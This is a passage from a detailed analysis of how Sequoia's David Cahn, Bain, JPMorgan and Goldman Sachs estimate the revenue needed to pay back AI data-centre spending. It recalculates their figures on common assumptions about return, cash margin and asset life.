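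|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 600 | 1,500 |
| 40% | 41% | 244 | 611 |
| 72% | 26% | 156 | 389 |

At 40% growth, the $500 billion revenue shortfall of 2024 shrinks to about $144 billion. Even that figure understates the shortfall, because nearly all of the $100 billion in AI revenue it assumes consisted of placeholders. OpenAI, which had the largest share of AI revenue, had revenue of $3.4 billion a year.

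Using actual spending gives an even lower figure for 2026. At a 10% return, the general formula required $434 billion that year from Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. At Cahn's return of zero, the requirement falls to about $330 billion. That is less than a quarter of the headline $1.5 trillion, the rest of which is due in later years.

The same reading applies to the $3 trillion, which is Cahn's total for the whole build-out since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. He adds up his four estimates, which come to $3.14 trillion. In a footnote he concedes that a precise total would use sales over the previous twelve months instead of run-rates, but he thinks $3 trillion is about right. The total is consistent with the spending data. The four companies' capex for 2023 to 2026, including guidance for 2026, comes to about $1.55 trillion, and doubling it gives $3.1 trillion. If the assets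 last five years, about $550 billion of that revenue should have arrived by the end of 2026. The industry would have to earn the other $2.5 trillion between 2027 and 2031, plus whatever revenue is needed to cover purchases after 2026.

### The railroad objection

The most common reply to Cahn's first post was that GPUs are like railroads. Somebody has to lay the track first, then the trains come, and then the farms and towns that depend on them. On this view, a gap between spending and revenue is normal in the early years of any large network.

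Cahn agrees with much of this. In Sequoia's 2024 post, he expects AI to create huge economic value but doubts that data centre owners will collect it. The owner of the only railway between San Francisco and Los Angeles can charge high prices because there is room for few rivals. But computing time is closer to a commodity, sold by the hour, and new AI clouds keep entering the market. In businesses with high fixed costs and low running costs, competition tends to push prices down towards running costs, as it has for airlines. In the general formula, the cash margin would then be close to zero, and no amount of usage would pay back the capital.

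The evidence on pricing power is mixed so far. New suppliers have kept coming. Nvidia's sales to smaller AI clouds, industrial firms and other enterprises grew by 195% in the year to October 2026, while its sales to hyperscalers grew by about 70%. But prices have not collapsed. In early 2026, a year's on-demand rent for a rack of Nvidia chips was still more than the rack's capital cost. In Sequoia's *The Game Theory of AI CapEx*, Cahn also describes the big cloud companies differently, as a ruthless oligopoly defending a $250 billion market, and says that this rivalry drives their spending along with optimism about AI. A small group of large sellers might keep prices above running costs, though not if they all build too much at once.

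His second reply is that the railroads ruined many of their investors. Speculative booms build useful things but also destroy a lot of capital, and it is hard to pick the winners in advance. Cheap computing left over from a glut would help start-ups and their customers, so he expects the harm to fall mainly on investors. The logic seems right to me, but it implies that revenue falling short of the required amount would be weak evidence about whether AI is useful.

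Chips also age much faster than track. The investor and writer Paul Kedrosky, whom Willison (2025) quotes, made this point in July 2025 and estimated that AI data centre spending, as a share of the economy, was about 20% of the railroads' peak. The four companies' capex has grown by about 75% since 2025, so on his estimate spending would now be roughly a third of that peak.

Appenzeller objected to the idea of "AI revenue". Companies spend over $200 billion a year on networking equipment, he argued, and nobody looks for $800 billion of networking software sales to justify it, because the payoff appears in products such as Google's adverts. He thought the world's $5 trillion of yearly spending on information technology could easily absorb $50 billion of GPUs. He is right that the revenue need not come from products sold as AI, so any count of AI sales is an incomplete test of Cahn's figure.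 His comparison with technology budgets is weaker now, because Nvidia's data-centre sales were 1% of that $5 trillion when he wrote and would be almost 9% at the October 2026 pace.

### Cahn's view in 2026

Revenue has improved more than Cahn expected. In 2023 and 2024 OpenAI accounted for most of the industry's sales. By July 2026 Cahn was citing a rumoured $60 billion run-rate for Anthropic, and he thought AI coding had created a clearer way to earn money from data centres than when he began the series.

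He also expects his formula to become less reliable and to produce estimates that are too low. Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and other custom chips need revenue to pay for them, as GPUs do, but they don't appear in Nvidia's sales. Higher memory prices and construction costs also make the rest of the data centre more expensive, so doubling the chip bill no longer covers the total. If Nvidia's products fell from 50% of the total cost to 40%, for example, the multiplier would have to rise from four to five, and the $1.5 trillion would become almost $1.9 trillion. Estimating from hyperscaler capex avoids both problems because capex includes custom chips and memory at the prices the companies paid.

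About a year after the $600 billion post, Cahn called its question "quaint" in *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina*, comparing it with the build-outs then under discussion, which he thought only artificial general intelligence could justify. At the end of November 2026, as technology shares fell, Cahn (2026) wrote in *Hope Amidst the AI Carnage* that capex had reached unsustainable levels even though the technology and its uses had never been stronger. He pointed to rapid progress in chip design, hardware engineering and battery research.

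He is more worried about the start-ups that rent the chips. Software companies survived the 2022 downturn by cutting staff, but most AI companies have few staff and spend almost all their money on GPUs. If investors stop funding them, he expects them to raise money at much lower valuations or go bankrupt. The data centres would then lose some of the customers whose payments are supposed to make up the $1.5 trillion.

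## Bain's capex-to-revenue ratio: from $2 trillion to $6 trillion

Bain forecasts what companies will spend about five years ahead and divides that by a capex-to-revenue ratio it thinks a cloud business can sustain, whereas Cahn multiplies what companies are buying now. In September 2025, Bain's method gave annual revenue of $2 trillion by 2030. In September 2026, it gave $6 trillion by 2031. Cahn's $1.5 trillion, by contrast, is lifetime revenue.

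### The 2025 estimate

Bain & Company's *How Can We Meet AI’s Insatiable Demand for Compute Power?* (2025) forecasts that computing will require 200 gigawatts of electrical power worldwide by 2030, half of it in the United States. Building the data centres to meet that demand would cost about $500 billion a year. Bain applied what it calls sustainable ratios of capex to revenue for cloud providers and concluded that $500 billion of capex corresponds to $2 trillion of revenue, a ratio of 25%. Bain does not say which providers or years the ratio comes from.

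Bain's demand forecast is an extrapolation. Its chart shows the computing used to train leading AI models growing 4.5-fold a year, while chip efficiency doubles only every two years, so the industry needs ever more chips and power. But a few developers decide how much computing to use for training the largest models, and that amount can grow for years before customers pay for it. Forecasting what customers would buy at a profitable price requires data on prices and customers, which the chapter doesn't include.

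Bain's spending forecast soon proved far too low. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend $720–740 billion in 2026. Even if only 75% of that is for AI, their AI spending would be about $550 billion, more than Bain thought the whole world would need to spend in 2030.

### The $800 billion shortfall

Bain's *Technology Report 2025* (Crawford, Hoecker and Aulanier, 2025) lists three sources that $2 trillion a year could come from. On-premise IT means the computers that companies run in their own buildings.

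| Source of money | $bn a year |
|---|---|
| Moving all on-premise IT to the cloud | 430 |
| Saving 20% on sales, marketing and customer support | 510 |
| Saving 20% on research and development (R&D) | 270 |
| Total | 1,210 |
| Revenue needed | 2,000 |
| Shortfall | 790, which Bain rounds to 800 |

Bain takes existing budgets, assumes that AI frees up part of them, and assumes that companies spend all the savings on data centres. A real company would keep some of the savings as profit or pass them on to customers through lower prices. On the other hand, Bain's list leaves out consumer subscriptions, advertising and new products. The $800 billion is therefore the gap that remains under Bain's funding assumptions, not a forecast of sales, and actual AI revenue could fall short of $2 trillion by much more or much less. Malik, in *AI Boom Or Bubble?*, nevertheless reported it as AI companies'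 likely revenue shortfall.

The $430 billion isn't really AI revenue either. If a company moves its payroll system to Amazon's cloud, Amazon needs servers to run it. At Bain's ratio, $430 billion of extra cloud revenue would come with about $108 billion of extra capex.

It is also unclear whose budgets Bain counted. The press release, Bain & Company's *$2 trillion in new revenue needed to fund AI’s scaling trend* (2025), describes the savings as those of US companies. If so, Bain compared the revenue needed worldwide with one country's budgets. The American half of the computing would need only $1 trillion of revenue, which the $1.21 trillion would more than cover. But a 20% saving of $270 billion implies an R&D budget of $1.35 trillion, which seems too high for US companies alone, so the press release may be wrong about the scope.

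Bain has since collected some evidence on the savings in a survey of executives at 951 companies with more than $100 million in revenue, completed in April 2026. Among the companies that measured their cost savings from AI, the largest group, 40%, had saved 10% or less, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The interviewer in Bain & Company's *Companies Are Spending More on AI Even as Returns Fall Short* gives the share as 50% and adds that companies had expected to save about twice as much. If we replace both 20% savings in the table with 10%, the shortfall rises from $800 billion to about $1.2 trillion. Companies may well save more by 2030 as AI improves. But 44% of them planned to fund their next AI projects largely from savings they had not yet achieved, which Bain called "a circular bet with a structural leak". Bain's own $800 billion calculation also depends on companies achieving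 such savings and spending them on AI.

### The 2026 revision

Dina (2026), in *AI needs $6tn a year by 2031*, reports that Bain expects yearly spending on AI infrastructure to reach up to $1.5 trillion by 2031, including upgrades to the chips, memory and networking in existing data centres. Dividing that by the same 25% ratio of capex to revenue gives $6 trillion in required revenue. This is three times the earlier $2 trillion only because the spending forecast tripled.

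Bain's spending forecast rose mostly because it now expects each gigawatt to cost more. In 2026 Bain forecast nearly 150 gigawatts of new capacity by 2030, which would almost triple the world's total. That implies a total of around 230 gigawatts, not much more than the 200 in the 2025 forecast. The 2025 forecast of $500 billion a year adds up to $2.5 trillion over five years. The 2025 press release describes all 200 gigawatts as new demand, which implies $12.5 billion per gigawatt. The chapter describes the 200 gigawatts as the total, and if 75–80 of them already existed, each new gigawatt would cost about $20 billion. The 2026 forecast is $5–6.5 trillion for the 150 new gigawatts, or roughly $33–43 billion each. Zhao uses a similar figure of at least $40 billion.

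Some of this increase may come from counting more equipment, because the 2025 chapter doesn't specify exactly what the $500 billion covers. The rest means customers have to pay much more for each gigawatt of computing. Newer chips do more work per watt, so each gigawatt gives customers more computing, but Bain's calculation doesn't show how much more.

Individual sites are growing too. 金融界's *贝恩最新研究：AI基建狂潮须6万亿美元年收入托底* (2026) reports that the largest AI data centres, such as Meta's Prometheus in Ohio, are approaching one gigawatt, and that Bain expects the largest campuses to reach nine gigawatts by the end of 2030. At Bain's cost per gigawatt, a nine-gigawatt campus would cost $300–390 billion.

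Bain also changed how it looks for the money. In place of budgets that companies could redirect, it now estimates the size of markets in 2031:

| Market | Revenue by 2031 ($bn a year) |
|---|---|
| Consumer subscriptions and advertising | 200–400 |
| Business uses, such as software development, sales and customer service | 1,000–1,400 |
| Chatbots that carry ads and replace much of web search | 100–200 or more |
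| Self-driving vehicles, drones and industrial automation | 400 |
| Physical AI (robots, simulations and digital copies of machines) | 900 |
| Products that do not exist yet | no figure |

The first two rows are the existing uses, which total $1.2–1.8 trillion. Subtracting that range from $6 trillion leaves a shortfall of $4.2–4.8 trillion, and Bain uses the lower figure. Quinn (2026), in *New Innovation Is Required to Fund AI’s $6 Trillion Buildout*, concludes that AI must create new sources of growth as well as raise productivity. Bain thinks paying for the build-out would require adding about 1% to the world's yearly growth rate.

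The new markets that Bain puts a figure on add up to only $1.4–1.5 trillion. Even if every market reaches the top of its range, Bain's estimates total $3.3 trillion, and the other $2.7 trillion has to come from products that nobody sells yet. Bain's examples are AI-driven drug discovery, mental health support, and new materials for batteries and chips. These could become large businesses, but 45% of the required revenue is a lot to leave without an estimate.

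Some of the figures are also generous. Bain gets the $900 billion for physical AI by assuming a 10% cut in R&D and manufacturing costs, which implies those costs total $9 trillion. As in 2025, customers would have to spend all of those savings on AI. Advertising appears in two rows, so the estimates for consumer AI and for chatbots that replace search may overlap.

It is also unclear whose revenue Bain's ratio uses. *$6T in annual AI revenue needed to pay off data center investments* (Cooter, 2026) describes the 25% as hyperscalers' capex divided by their own revenue, whereas Dina describes it as capex divided by the industry's revenue. The difference matters because the table counts what customers pay, and a company selling an AI product passes only part of that on to its cloud provider. If product companies pass on half, the $1.8 trillion from existing uses provides only $0.9 trillion of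 cloud revenue, which is $5.1 trillion short if the $6 trillion refers to cloud revenue. Google would be less affected, because it sells AI products from its own data centres.

The shortfall grew from $800 billion to $4.2 trillion because the requirement rose by $4 trillion, from $2 trillion to $6 trillion. The money Bain could identify, excluding the new markets, also rose, from about $1.2 trillion to as much as $1.8 trillion, so the larger shortfall does not mean that the outlook for AI revenue has become five times worse.

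### Comparing 25% with real companies

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, is probably the best comparison, because Amazon reports AWS's revenue separately from that of its retail business. According to 赵, AWS's capex was 27–33% of its revenue from 2018 to 2023, so the ratio was already above Bain's before the AI boom. It has since risen above 40%, and Platformonomics puts it at over 75% for 2025.

Microsoft's ratio was lower in 2025, at 39%, but its guidance for 2026 implies 44% more capex. If its revenue grows by 20%, for example, the ratio will reach about 47%. Meta's guidance implies nearly twice as much capex as in 2025, so its ratio has probably risen as well.

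Telecoms companies and utilities spend a smaller share of their revenue on capex. 赵 reports that China's three big telecoms operators spent 20–24% from 2021 to 2023, while they were building 5G networks and computing capacity, and have spent less than 18% since. European operators' spending peaked at about 20% of revenue and has fallen to around 15%. China's two main power grid companies also spend about 15%. The chip maker TSMC spent about 50% of its revenue at its 2021–2022 peak and still had an operating margin of nearly 50%.

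赵 concludes that any ratio from 15% to 40% is reasonable for AI, and picks 35% to represent a period of fairly heavy investment. The next table applies these ratios to Bain's $1.5 trillion.

| Capex-to-revenue ratio | Similar to | Revenue needed for $1.5tn of capex ($tn a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | Chinese power grids, European telecoms in 2026 | 10.0 |
| 20% | European telecoms at their peak | 7.5 |
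| 25% | Bain's assumption | 6.0 |
| 30% | AWS, 2018–2023 | 5.0 |
| 35% | 赵's assumption for AI | 4.3 |
| 50% | TSMC at its peak | 3.0 |
| 75% | AWS in 2025 | 2.0 |

If capex is 35% of revenue, Bain's shortfall falls from $4.2 trillion to $2.5 trillion. 赵 still estimates that more revenue is needed than Bain does, $8–10 trillion a year, because he applies the 35% to $3–4 trillion of capex in 2030. That capex forecast is about 80 gigawatts of new American capacity in a single year multiplied by at least $40 billion per gigawatt. 赵 can foresee about $3 trillion of revenue from cloud services, consumer subscriptions and coding, which leaves about $7 trillion unexplained. Part of the $3 trillion may be double-counted, since companies that sell coding tools spend some of their revenue on cloud services.

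### The margin and growth behind the ratio

These comparisons show what companies have spent, but not what they could afford. The general formula gives the capex-to-revenue ratio at which the spending pays back. The table holds the return at 10% and the asset life at five years.

| Capex growth per year | Cash margin at which 25% is right | Revenue needed for $1.5tn of capex at a 50% margin ($tn a year) |
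|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33% | 4.0 |
| 10% | 25% | 3.0 |
| 20% | 20% | 2.4 |
| 40% | 13% | 1.6 |

So a capex-to-revenue ratio of 25% is right for an industry that has stopped growing and keeps a third of its revenue after running costs. If it kept half instead, still with no growth, $6 trillion of revenue on $1.5 trillion of yearly capex would give investors a return of about 29% a year, far more than the minimum that would justify the spending.

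Bain's 25% ratio is more plausible when some of the capex goes on long-lived buildings. Suppose a company has spent the same amount every year for 20 years, with 35% going on buildings that last 20 years and the rest on equipment that lasts five. The buildings tie up capital for longer, so the company needs more revenue for each dollar of yearly capex, and a 25% ratio is right if its cash margin is 42%. The same effect explains why power grids have low ratios. If a grid's equipment lasts 40 years and its owners require a 6% return, a ratio of 15% is consistent with a cash margin of 40%. A grid's ratio is therefore a poor guide for a company whose main assets are chips.

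The revenue required in 2031 depends on how quickly spending reaches $1.5 trillion a year. Bain expects Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta and Oracle to spend $780 billion in 2026. Reaching $1.5 trillion in 2031 would take growth of 14% a year, although the two figures don't cover quite the same spending. On that path, and with a 50% margin, the industry would need $2.7 trillion of revenue in 2031. But TrendForce expects nine companies to spend over $1.5 trillion as early as 2027. If spending jumps to $1.5 trillion that year and then stays there, more of the assets will already be in use by 2031, and the industry would need about $3.7 trillion of revenue that year.

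With a 30% margin, the two paths require $4.5 trillion and $6.1 trillion in revenue. Bain's $6 trillion is therefore about right if competition keeps margins low and spending soon stops growing. If margins are closer to 50%, $6 trillion is roughly twice what investors need.

The ratio works even less well for a single year of the boom. At 25%, the $780 billion of capex for 2026 would require $3.1 trillion of revenue. Assuming 40% growth and a 50% margin, the general formula gives about $840 billion, because most of the assets have only just started to earn.

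### A forecast that depends on its own answer

Bain's calculation is partly circular. In 2025 Bain assumed a level of demand for computing, calculated the capex needed to meet it, and then calculated the revenue needed to pay for that capex. But revenue is what customers pay for the computing they demand. If customers won't pay $2 trillion, the demand Bain assumed won't exist, at least not at a profitable price, and companies have no reason to keep building for it.

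The 2026 version is less obviously circular. David Crawford, who chairs Bain's technology practice, says that companies are building well ahead of demand, so near-term spending does not depend on existing customers. But shareholders and lenders are unlikely to provide $1.5 trillion for data centres in 2031 if the purchases of 2027 to 2030 have earned far too little.

The $6 trillion is the revenue the AI industry would need to sustain $1.5 trillion a year of infrastructure spending if capex is 25% of revenue. At the same ratio, revenue of $3 trillion would sustain $750 billion of capex, about what the largest companies are already spending. If revenue reached only the $1.8 trillion that Bain expects from existing uses, the industry could sustain $450 billion, and the companies would have to cut back sharply from the 2026 level.

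Bain acknowledges much of this. Its 2025 report warns readers not to treat its projections as "definitive forecasts", and the chapter lists unaffordable economics, better algorithms, technological breakthroughs and supply shortages as things that could slow the growth of computing. Crawford also made the 2025 forecast conditional on the current scaling laws, the observed tendency of AI models to improve as developers use more computing.

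Bain chose both the ratio and the 2031 spending forecast behind the $6 trillion figure, so the figure isn't evidence of what any hyperscaler believes. The companies have given investors figures for 2026 and broad hints about 2027. A manager who approved this year's budget may expect a $6 trillion industry, may expect a $3 trillion industry with good margins, or may plan to stop building if the customers don't come.

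## Target-return estimates by JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs

JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs both start from the return investors should earn, which Cahn and Bain leave out. JPMorgan estimated in November 2025 that this return would require $650 billion of revenue a year, and Goldman estimated in September 2026 that it would require $1.42 trillion over three years. Both estimates depend on generous assumptions. JPMorgan's holds only if the data centres never wear out, and Goldman's only if running costs are about 7% of revenue.

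### JPMorgan's $650 billion

JPMorgan estimated that a 10% return on the AI investments it modelled through 2030 would require about $650 billion of annual revenue "into perpetuity", according to Tom's Hardware's *J.P. Morgan calls out AI spend, says $650 billion in annual revenue*. The estimate comes from a report on how companies will finance data centres. Bloomberg's *AI’s $5 Trillion Cost Needs Every Debt Market, JPMorgan Says* (2025) puts the cost of the build-out at $5 trillion, and Estrada gives the bank's original estimate as $5.1 trillion.

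A perpetuity is a payment that arrives every year forever. At a return of r, a perpetuity of C dollars a year is worth C / r today, so $650 billion a year at 10% is worth $6.5 trillion. The general formula gives the same answer, because the capital recovery factor falls toward r as the asset life grows. To return 10%, JPMorgan's $5.1 trillion would need to produce $510 billion a year after running costs. That leaves $140 billion of the $650 billion for running costs, a cash margin of 78%.

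The 78% margin is inferred, because neither Tom's Hardware nor J.P. Morgan Asset Management, which restated the figure in January 2026, gives a margin or an asset life. It is also calculated as if the $5.1 trillion were spent all at once. If companies spread the spending evenly over five years and earned nothing until the year after, the unpaid returns would bring the total owed to investors to about $6.2 trillion. Investors would then need $620 billion of the $650 billion, a margin of 96%. Some revenue will arrive during the build-out, so the margin JPMorgan had in mind was probably lower.

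A perpetuity works like an interest-only mortgage. The $510 billion pays 10% a year on the $5.1 trillion but never repays the principal. That is reasonable for land, which the owner can sell, but old servers are worth very little. If all the assets lasted five years, the owners would need $1.35 trillion a year after running costs to earn the same 10%, or about $1.7 trillion of revenue at the same 78% margin. Even with no running costs, $650 billion of revenue a year would give a 10% return only if the assets lasted 16 years.

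The owners have to keep replacing the equipment to collect revenue forever. If 65% of the $5.1 trillion buys equipment that lasts five years and 35% buys buildings that last 20, replacing them as they wear out would cost about $750 billion a year. That is more than the $650 billion, before electricity or any return. With replacement included, a 10% return would require about $1.1 trillion a year after running costs, which means revenue of $1.4 trillion at a 78% margin or $2.2 trillion at 50%.

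Market forecasts of capex support the same conclusion. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows forecast spending levelling off at $1.1–1.2 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030. Some of that will add capacity, but in 2030 alone the companies would spend nearly twice the annual revenue figure in JPMorgan's estimate. Goldman's *Tracking Trillions* (Lee and Greenbaum, 2026) found that small changes in how often companies replace AI chips change total spending by hundreds of billions of dollars.

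A perpetuity is a better approximation for power plants and other assets that last for decades, which JPMorgan's total may include. Computing hardware also gets cheaper, so replacing it costs less than the original purchase. If the price of the hardware for a given amount of computing fell by 20% a year, replacing it after five years would cost about a third as much. But competitors could buy the same cheaper chips, which would push down the price they all charge for computing, so an owner who replaced only the original capacity couldn't expect to keep earning $650 billion.

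JPMorgan said it feared that AI would repeat the fibre-optic build-out, with revenue arriving too slowly to justify further investment. A constant perpetuity leaves out this risk because it assumes revenue starts immediately. If the $650 billion a year starts three years late, its present value falls from $6.5 trillion to $4.9 trillion, which is less than the data centres cost, even before operating costs.

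An article by J.P. Morgan Asset Management also made the $650 billion easier to misread by describing it as the revenue needed for a 10% return on "current AI investments" and putting hyperscaler capex for the year at $533 billion. The original estimate covers everything JPMorgan expected companies to invest through 2030. For $533 billion of capex, the required revenue would be only about $68 billion a year by JPMorgan's method.

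### JPMorgan's 2026 updates

In June 2026 JPMorgan raised its capex estimate to $5.5 trillion. Scaling the revenue figure in proportion gives about $700 billion a year, but this still wrongly assumes that the assets never wear out.

The bank now expects debt to supply $4.1 trillion of the total, or about three-quarters, according to Estrada. If lenders charged 7% on that debt, a 10% return on the whole investment would give shareholders a return of about 19% on their own money.

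J.P. Morgan forecasts 2026 capex of $697 billion for the five largest US hyperscalers, which is $173 billion, or a third, more than it expected at the start of the year. Its forecast for total spending through 2030 rose by only 8%. The two forecasts cover different companies, but together they suggest that the bank mostly expects the spending to come sooner.

### How Goldman reaches $1.42 trillion

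Goldman's internet analysts, led by Eric Sheridan, expect Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX to spend $1.73 trillion on AI computing in 2026 and 2027. They calculated how much revenue these assets would have to bring in between 2028 and 2030.

Their target is a 15% return on invested capital (ROIC), which is a year's operating profit after tax divided by the capital invested. 张, in *AI资本开支冲向1.7万亿美元，回报要达到什么水平才算合理？*, gives most of the inputs. About 70% of the money buys servers, chips and networking equipment, which Goldman writes off over five years. The other 30% buys land and buildings, written off over 15. Each gigawatt of capacity costs $42 billion to build and $836 million a year to run, so $1.73 trillion buys about 41 gigawatts. The yearly revenue then adds up as follows:

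| Item | $bn a year |
|---|---|
| Depreciation of $1.21tn of computing equipment over 5 years | 242 |
| Depreciation of $518bn of land and buildings over 15 years | 35 |
| Operating profit before tax | 164 |
| Running costs of 41 gigawatts | 34 |
| Required revenue | 475 |

At $475 billion a year, the computing equipment would bring in $1.42 trillion over three years and about $2.4 trillion over the five years it should work.

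Goldman calculates profit in an unusual way, applying the 15% to average yearly capex of $863 billion to get $129.5 billion after tax. The companies' total outlay will be twice the yearly average, so the profit is only 7.5% of it. Using half the outlay is defensible because an asset written off evenly has an average book value of half its cost. But the resulting 15% isn't comparable to r in the general formula. If revenue starts a year after the purchase and lasts five years, and the buildings are then worth their remaining book value, the discounted return is about 10.5% after tax, close to JPMorgan's 10%.

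Applying the 15% return to the full $1.73 trillion would raise required revenue to about $640 billion a year, or $1.9 trillion over the three years. Goldman's range includes this case, because a 30% return on half the capital is the same profit as 15% on all of it. 张 reports three-year revenue of $908 billion to $1.89 trillion for returns from 0% to 30%.

The running costs look too low for most of the companies' business. They are 7% of revenue, which implies a cash margin of 93%. A gigawatt of equipment running all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, so at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour the electricity alone would cost about $610 million. That leaves about $220 million of the assumed running costs, which might pay for technicians and maintenance, but hardly for salespeople, software engineers or the researchers who develop AI models. Goldman's result is best read as the rent that bare computing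 capacity has to earn. At a cash margin of 60%, the same assets would need about $730 billion of revenue a year.

Asset life matters nearly as much. If the computing equipment lasted three years, depreciation would rise by about $160 billion a year and required revenue would reach $635 billion.

The cost per gigawatt may also be too low for the newest equipment. According to 张, Nvidia expects revenue of about $40 billion per gigawatt from Rubin, its next generation of systems, compared with $25 billion from the current one. If Rubin systems made up 70% of a data centre's cost, each gigawatt would cost $57 billion. The total of $1.42 trillion would barely change, because Goldman fixes the capex and the companies would get fewer gigawatts for it. But each gigawatt would have to earn over $15 billion a year instead of $11.6 billion. Rubin does more computing per gigawatt, so customers wouldn't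 necessarily pay higher prices.

### What Goldman leaves out

Goldman excludes leases, separate legal entities that own data centres, and computing that the companies rent from others. 赵 puts the AI industry's off-balance-sheet commitments at about $3 trillion. Some of these commitments are spread over many years, so adding the full $3 trillion to the $1.73 trillion would be wrong. The companies will still have to pay them out of the same revenue.

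The calculation also leaves out purchases after 2027, although Goldman expects the six companies to spend another $4.14 trillion from 2028 to 2030. Multiplying this by the ratio of revenue to capex in the first calculation, 0.82, gives a further $3.4 trillion of required revenue. The companies would not need all of that by 2030, because equipment bought in 2029 will earn most of its revenue later. If they spent $1.38 trillion in each of the three years and new assets started earning the following year, they would need about $1.2 trillion of revenue in 2030 on Goldman's assumptions, instead of the $475 billion that the headline implies.

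### Why Goldman expects good returns

Goldman's main evidence is the backlog, the value of signed contracts for services not yet delivered. The cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet had a combined backlog of $1.69 trillion in the second quarter of 2026, 152% more than a year earlier. Goldman calculates that the three companies need $1 trillion of revenue from 2028 to 2030, or 59% of the backlog. The share is 40% for Microsoft, 68% for Amazon and 78% for Alphabet.

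This comparison makes the companies' position look better than it is. The backlog includes commitments unrelated to the cloud, and much of it comes from a few AI developers that depend on investors' money, as 赵 points out. Customers will also use some of the contracted services before 2028 or after 2030. Part of the revenue has to pay for data centres that the companies built before 2026 or will build after 2027. The backlog is good evidence that customers want the capacity, but it doesn't show that 59% of the contracts would be enough to pay for this $1.73 trillion.

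Prices are probably the stronger argument. Goldman's target return requires $11.6 billion a year from each gigawatt. Morgan Stanley assumes that renting out AI chips brings in $22.9 billion per gigawatt, according to 赵, so rents could fall by about half before the return dropped below Goldman's target. 赵 concludes that the revenue is mathematically achievable if prices stay near their current level. 金融界's *高盛测算AI算力豪赌* (2026) also reports that current computing prices are well above Goldman's long-run assumption, while supply is tight and demand is accelerating.

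Unused capacity would use up much of this cushion. Goldman assumes customers use 60% of the capacity in 2028, 80% in 2029 and 85% in 2030. If Morgan Stanley's $22.9 billion is for a fully rented gigawatt, a gigawatt at 60% use would bring in $13.7 billion, and prices could then fall by only 16%.

The companies are more optimistic than Goldman. Amazon told investors that its servers and networking equipment break even after about three years and last five or six, which is a return of 20–24% a year if the cash arrives evenly. Oracle reported returns near the top of a 20–30% range on its large projects, and SpaceX said its AI computing currently pays for itself in about a year. These companies have an incentive to report high returns because they need investors to support their spending, but Goldman also thinks they almost certainly earn more than 15% on what they have already built. Goldman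 says it did its calculation to respond to investors who fear negative returns.

### Two other Goldman figures

A second Goldman team, led by Ryan Hammond, published a lower estimate the same month. 东方财富网's *高盛料明年超大规模云服务商AI资本支出增长逾50%至1.2万亿美元* (2026) reports the team's estimate that five hyperscalers would need about $300 billion of AI revenue a year to break even. Sheridan's zero-return case requires $920 billion over three years, or about $307 billion a year, so the two teams' figures look consistent, although Hammond expects somewhat more capex.

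In January, Goldman's Ben Snider noted that the big technology companies used to earn profits two or three times as large as their investment, as Fortune (2026) reports. With capex averaging $500 billion a year from 2025 to 2027, maintaining the returns investors are used to would take over $1 trillion of yearly profit, far more than the $129.5 billion in Sheridan's calculation. Snider's figure covers the profits of whole companies, including advertising and retail, and is based on their past profitability, so a company could fall far short of it and still earn more than its cost of capital on AI.

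### The estimates on a common basis

The next table sets out the terms of the main estimates. The margins for JPMorgan and Goldman are the ones that their results imply.

| Estimate | Capex covered ($bn) | Published revenue ($bn) | Return | Cash margin | Asset life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequoia, September 2023 | 100 | 200, lifetime | 0% | 50% | Not needed |
| Sequoia, June 2024 | 300 | 600, lifetime | 0% | 50% | Not needed |
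| Sequoia, June 2025 | 420 | 840, lifetime | 0% | 50% | Not needed |
| Bain, September 2025 | 500 a year | 2,000 a year | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| JPMorgan, November 2025 | 5,100 in total | 650 a year | 10% | 78% | For ever |
| Sequoia, July 2026 | 750 | 1,500, lifetime | 0% | 50% | Not needed |
| Bain, September 2026 | 1,500 a year | 6,000 a year | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
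| Goldman, September 2026 | 1,730 in total | 1,420 over three years | 15% of average yearly capex | 93% | 5 and 15 years |

To make the estimates comparable, the table below converts each one to annual revenue and then recalculates it with a 10% return, a 50% margin and a five-year life. It spreads Sequoia's lifetime figures over five years. For Bain, it assumes that capex has been constant for five years, so that five years' purchases are in use.

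| Estimate | Assets in use ($bn) | Published revenue per year ($bn) | Published revenue per $100 of assets ($) | Recalculated revenue per year ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequoia, 2023 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 53 |
| Sequoia, 2024 | 300 | 120 | 40 | 158 |
| Sequoia, 2025 | 420 | 168 | 40 | 222 |
| Bain, 2025 | 2,500 | 2,000 | 80 | 1,320 |
| JPMorgan, 2025 | 5,100 | 650 | 13 | 2,690 |
| Sequoia, 2026 | 750 | 300 | 40 | 396 |
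| Bain, 2026 | 7,500 | 6,000 | 80 | 3,960 |
| Goldman, 2026 | 1,730 | 475 | 27 | 910 |

Bain's estimate requires six times as much revenue as JPMorgan's for the same $100 of assets, entirely because their methods differ. Under common assumptions, every estimate requires $53 of revenue a year per $100 of assets, and the totals differ only because the estimates cover different amounts of capex.

Differences in method reversed the order of the 2025 estimates. Bain's published figure of $2 trillion was three times JPMorgan's $650 billion, but JPMorgan's estimate covered twice as many assets and requires twice as much revenue on the common basis. Bain's $6 trillion estimate is nine times JPMorgan's figure as published but only 1.5 times after recalculation. JPMorgan's and Goldman's published figures are similar, at $650 billion and $475 billion a year, but JPMorgan's recalculated figure is three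 times Goldman's because it counts three times as much capex.

Replacing Goldman's 93% margin with 50% accounts for nearly all of the increase in its figure from $475 billion to $910 billion. For JPMorgan, the shorter asset life adds about $1.1 trillion and the lower margin adds another $1 trillion.

The shared assumptions are debatable. An 80% margin, which may be more realistic for a company that only rents out computing, would lower the $53 to $33 and JPMorgan's $2.69 trillion to $1.68 trillion. Assuming the buildings last 20 years would lower every figure by about a fifth. Neither change affects the ratios between the estimates.

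Peter Berezin of BCA Research has an even higher estimate, reported by Zhao. He thinks that paying for data centres at the current rate of spending could require as much as $10 trillion of AI revenue a year. If that rate is about $1 trillion a year and continues indefinitely, the common assumptions give $2.6 trillion of revenue a year. To get $10 trillion, the cash margin would have to be about 13%, far below anything JPMorgan or Goldman assumes.

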